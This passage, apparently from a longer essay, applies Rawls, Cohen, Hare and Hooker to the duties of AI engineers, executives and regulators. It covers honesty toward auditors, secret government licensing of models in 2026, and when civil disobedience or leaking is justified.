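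*Monism, dualism, and supervenience* objects that Murphy fails to explain how principles of justice can apply to individuals. It also objects that Thomas Nagel, who defends the opposite view, fails to explain why individuals don't have to secure justice. The objection to Murphy has some force. An audit law can give every developer the same standard and a right of appeal, but an engineer can't provide either by herself and can at most act for the same purposes on a smaller scale.

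### Cohen on choices within just rules

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought Rawls asked too little of talented people. Suppose a surgeon will work full time for $1 million a year but only half time for $300,000. Rawls's principle that inequalities must help the worst-off seems to permit the higher salary, because her patients include poor people who gain from the extra operations. In *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1992), Cohen objected that if she could do the same work for less but won't, the inequality is necessary only because of her choice. He argued that someone who sincerely believed in Rawls's principle would not demand the extra money.

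Cohen compared her argument to a kidnapper's. The kidnapper says that children should be with their parents, and that this child will go home only if the parents pay, so the parents should pay. A friend could give the parents the same advice without shame, but the kidnapper can't, because he is the one making the child's return depend on payment.

An analyst who judges an AI rule by its predicted effects has to treat people's likely behaviour as a fact, even if they should behave differently. Suppose a chief executive warns a legislature that an audit law would make the world less safe because he would move his research to a country without one. An analyst who believes him should include the move in the prediction, and the legislature may be right to weaken the law. But the executive can't use the prediction to justify moving, since he could decide to stay, and a moral judgment of him is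 about whether he should.

Rawls's defenders answered that his principles apply only to the basic structure. Cohen replied in *Where the Action Is* (1997) that they can't justify excluding personal choices from that structure. He argued that if the basic structure matters because it affects people's lives so deeply, it should include customs and family habits, which consist largely of personal choices. Limiting it to laws that the state enforces would leave these out, even though their effects are equally deep.

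Andrew Williams gave perhaps the best answer in *Incentives, Inequality, and Publicity* (1998). He argued that rules of justice must be public, so that people can check whether others are following them. But nobody can tell whether the surgeon wants $1 million because she is greedy or because she finds the long hours miserable. Cohen thought this demanded too much precision. He pointed out that people in wartime Britain expected one another to "do their bit", though nobody could say exactly how much that was.

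*Institutions and Social Justice* also defends Rawls's division against both Cohen and Murphy. Some of the disagreement may be about the word "justice". *On the Conceptual Status of Justice* argues that if justice is a basic value, as Cohen believed, it plausibly extends to personal life. If justice is instead a set of principles that people adopt for institutions after considering everything relevant, the case for extending it is weaker. Either way, the executive's threat can be criticized, if only as a failure of honesty or public spirit. Cases are harder when a person breaks no rule and deceives nobody, such as when an AI researcher takes a very high salary that could have paid for ten safety testers.

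### How results can justify a personal rule

People who care only about results still have good reason to want engineers to follow firm rules. Suppose 100 engineers each decide that misleading an auditor just this once would do more good than harm. Ninety are right, and each saves her company $1 million in pointless delay. The other ten are wrong, and each lets through a fault that does $50 million of damage. The lies save $90 million and cost $500 million, so following a rule against misleading auditors would have been better by $410 million, even though breaking it was the better choice in nine cases out of ten. The lies would also harm honest engineers, because auditors would no longer believe them.

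The British philosopher R. M. Hare built this idea into a theory in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At what he called the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they have learned thoroughly. At the critical level, they work out which principles would have the best results if people learned them, and what to do when two principles conflict. The engineer needs the intuitive level on Friday afternoon, when she is tired and her manager is waiting. She could use the critical level a year later, as a member of a committee revising her profession's code.

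In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Brad Hooker argues that an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the best expected results if nearly everyone in each new generation accepted it. The results include the burden of teaching the code, and Hooker gives some extra weight to the worst-off. For Hare, a lie to an auditor could still be right if it actually had the best results, although the engineer should distrust her own belief that it would. Hooker would call the lie wrong even if it did slightly more good than telling the truth.

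Critics call this rule worship because it tells people to follow a rule meant to do good even when breaking it would do more good. Hooker answered that his theory doesn't begin with a duty to do as much good as possible. He defended it as the account that best fits and explains the moral beliefs people hold after careful thought. His code also includes a rule about preventing disasters, which would allow an engineer to lie to an auditor who was planning to steal a model for terrorists.

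The code can allow one exception without allowing another for every case in which breaking the rule would do more good, because the exceptions themselves have effects. It therefore need not give the same advice as calculating each time. If auditors knew that engineers felt free to lie whenever lying seemed best, they would have to doubt every statement. A manager with a deadline would also judge too many cases to be exceptional.

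Someone who believes in duties for their own sake will say that the lie is wrong because it treats the auditor as a thing to manipulate, and that all this reasoning misses that. In ordinary cases, though, she and Hooker would give the engineer the same advice.

### What a good forecast does not entitle a government to do

A regulator that correctly predicts harm from a model still needs legal authority to intervene. It should apply rules that the developer could have read beforehand, and the developer should be able to appeal. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that a ruler who keeps the rules secret fails to make law at all, because people can't follow rules they don't know.

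Freedom of speech also limits licensing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court held that a censor who wants to ban a film must go to court quickly and prove that the law doesn't protect the film. A federal appeals court decided in 2000 that the First Amendment also protects computer source code. It is less clear how far that reasoning extends to a model's weights, which no human can read, but requiring a licence to publish research about a model would certainly raise a free speech problem.

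Some people regard these limits as rights that individuals hold whatever the consequences. Others value them as rules that usually produce good results. The two views can lead to different conclusions when a government seems able to prevent a disaster by acting in secret.

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 came close to setting up such a system, although it was formally voluntary. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) explains that the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models the framework covered. The government and the developers would then choose "trusted partners" to get early access. The order did not define these partners or specify how long their privileged access would last, so a model might never reach anyone else. It cited no statute that would let the government make the process compulsory, and the only outside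 group it mentioned as helping to design the framework was AI developers.

Suppose officials using a classified test find that a new model can shut down hospital networks. They privately persuade the developer to hold it back, the hospitals fix their systems, and no attack happens. The result may seem to justify the secrecy.

The defence is serious because a published test could show criminals where to attack and help developers train their models to pass it, and Congress might take years to pass a law. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), which is highly critical of the administration, accepts that criminals could use a model like Claude Mythos to freeze payment networks and shut down hospitals.

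But security justifies hiding only the test questions and any flaw that hospitals haven't fixed yet, not the legal basis for the decision, the general standard, the number of models held back or the way officials choose trusted partners. Urgency can justify delaying a hearing until after officials act, but not skipping it. A law could let officials block a model for 14 days and then require them to convince a judge in a closed court.

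Openness can also improve the decisions. Rawls observed that discussion helps even impartial legislators, because each knows things the others don't. But he warned that people who influence one another don't make independent judgments. If three officials each have an 80% chance of judging a model correctly and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. Most of that gain disappears if all three rely on the same classified test. An outside expert who could see the standard might notice what the test had missed.

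Some evidence suggests that secret procedures let errors through. The US court that approves surveillance in national security cases usually hears only from the government. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The judges had approved all four applications, and nobody in the courtroom had the job of finding the mistakes. The case was unusually controversial and may not be typical.

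Secrecy also makes it easier to punish critics. In February 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms that restricted the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge concluded that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. Anthropic could challenge the label because it knew about it, but a developer held up in a classified review might have no formal decision to challenge.

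Someone who judges only by results can't rule out secrecy in advance. Goodin, himself a utilitarian, finds secret utilitarian government unwelcome but won't reject it before calculating the consequences. He complains, though, that it leaves no room for politics, since citizens can't debate a policy they don't know about.

The hospital example shows at most that one secret decision did some good. Defenders of a permanent power of secret approval would have to justify it by also counting the cases in which officials made mistakes or helped their friends, and secrecy prevents outsiders from counting them. An official who must exceed her authority in an emergency can at least report it afterwards and ask for approval. Abraham Lincoln did this in 1861, when he suspended the right to challenge imprisonment in court and then defended the decision to Congress.

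### When the rule is bad or missing

An engineer may also have to act under a law that is useless or harmful, or without any law at all. Rawls thought everyone has a natural duty to support just institutions and to help create those that don't yet exist, if the burden isn't too great. Where there is no audit law, an engineer might fulfil this duty by answering a legislator's questions honestly or signing a public letter.

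*The natural duty of justice in non-ideal circumstances* argues that this duty becomes less demanding as fewer people comply with justice. People's moral obligations then come mostly from the duty of beneficence, the duty to help people. If the engineer knows that her company's model can break into a hospital's computers, her strongest reason to have someone warn the hospital is that patients could die, a reason that doesn't depend on any theory of institutions.

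Doing more than a weak law requires is often easy. A company can report a break-in that falls just short of the legal definition, and an executive can hire an auditor before the law requires one. Competition is a fair excuse for skipping some expensive precautions, but a poor one for not reporting a break-in, which can be done by email.

Suppose the law requires a form that everyone in the industry thinks is useless. The person responsible for it should normally fill it in and campaign to abolish it. If developers obeyed only the rules they agreed with, the most careless companies would be the first to exempt themselves. As Rawls put it, a citizen may be bound to comply with a law but "is not required to think" it just.

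Resistance becomes a serious option when a law requires someone to take part in a grave wrong. For example, a secrecy order might forbid an engineer to tell hospitals about a software flaw because the government wants to use it for spying. The danger is realistic. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows to itself for years, and hackers obtained and published the tool it had built to exploit the flaw. In May 2017 criminals used that tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England. Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

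The engineer could refuse to work on the spying tool, complain to an inspector general or a congressional committee with security clearance, or resign. If those steps failed, she might consider breaking the law. Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually with the aim of changing a law or policy. The person acts openly and accepts the legal penalty, which helps convince others that she is sincere. The law she breaks can be different from the one she is protesting against. The engineer would fit the definition if she blocked the entrance to a data centre and waited for the police, but not if she secretly sabotaged the computers.

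An anonymous leak to a journalist doesn't fit Rawls's account of civil disobedience, because the leaker hides and avoids the penalty. The leak might still be right, since Rawls said he was not claiming that civil disobedience was the only justifiable form of dissent. He also had in mind a nearly just democracy in which a minority appeals to principles that the majority already shares. An engineer protesting about a risk would have to explain why the risk is an injustice as well as a mistake, perhaps because the people it could kill have had no chance to refuse it.

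What she discloses matters as much as whether she has a right to disclose it. If she tells the public that the government is hiding a dangerous flaw in hospital software, she pressures officials to fix it. But if she publishes the details of the flaw, criminals may be able to use it before hospitals can install a fix.
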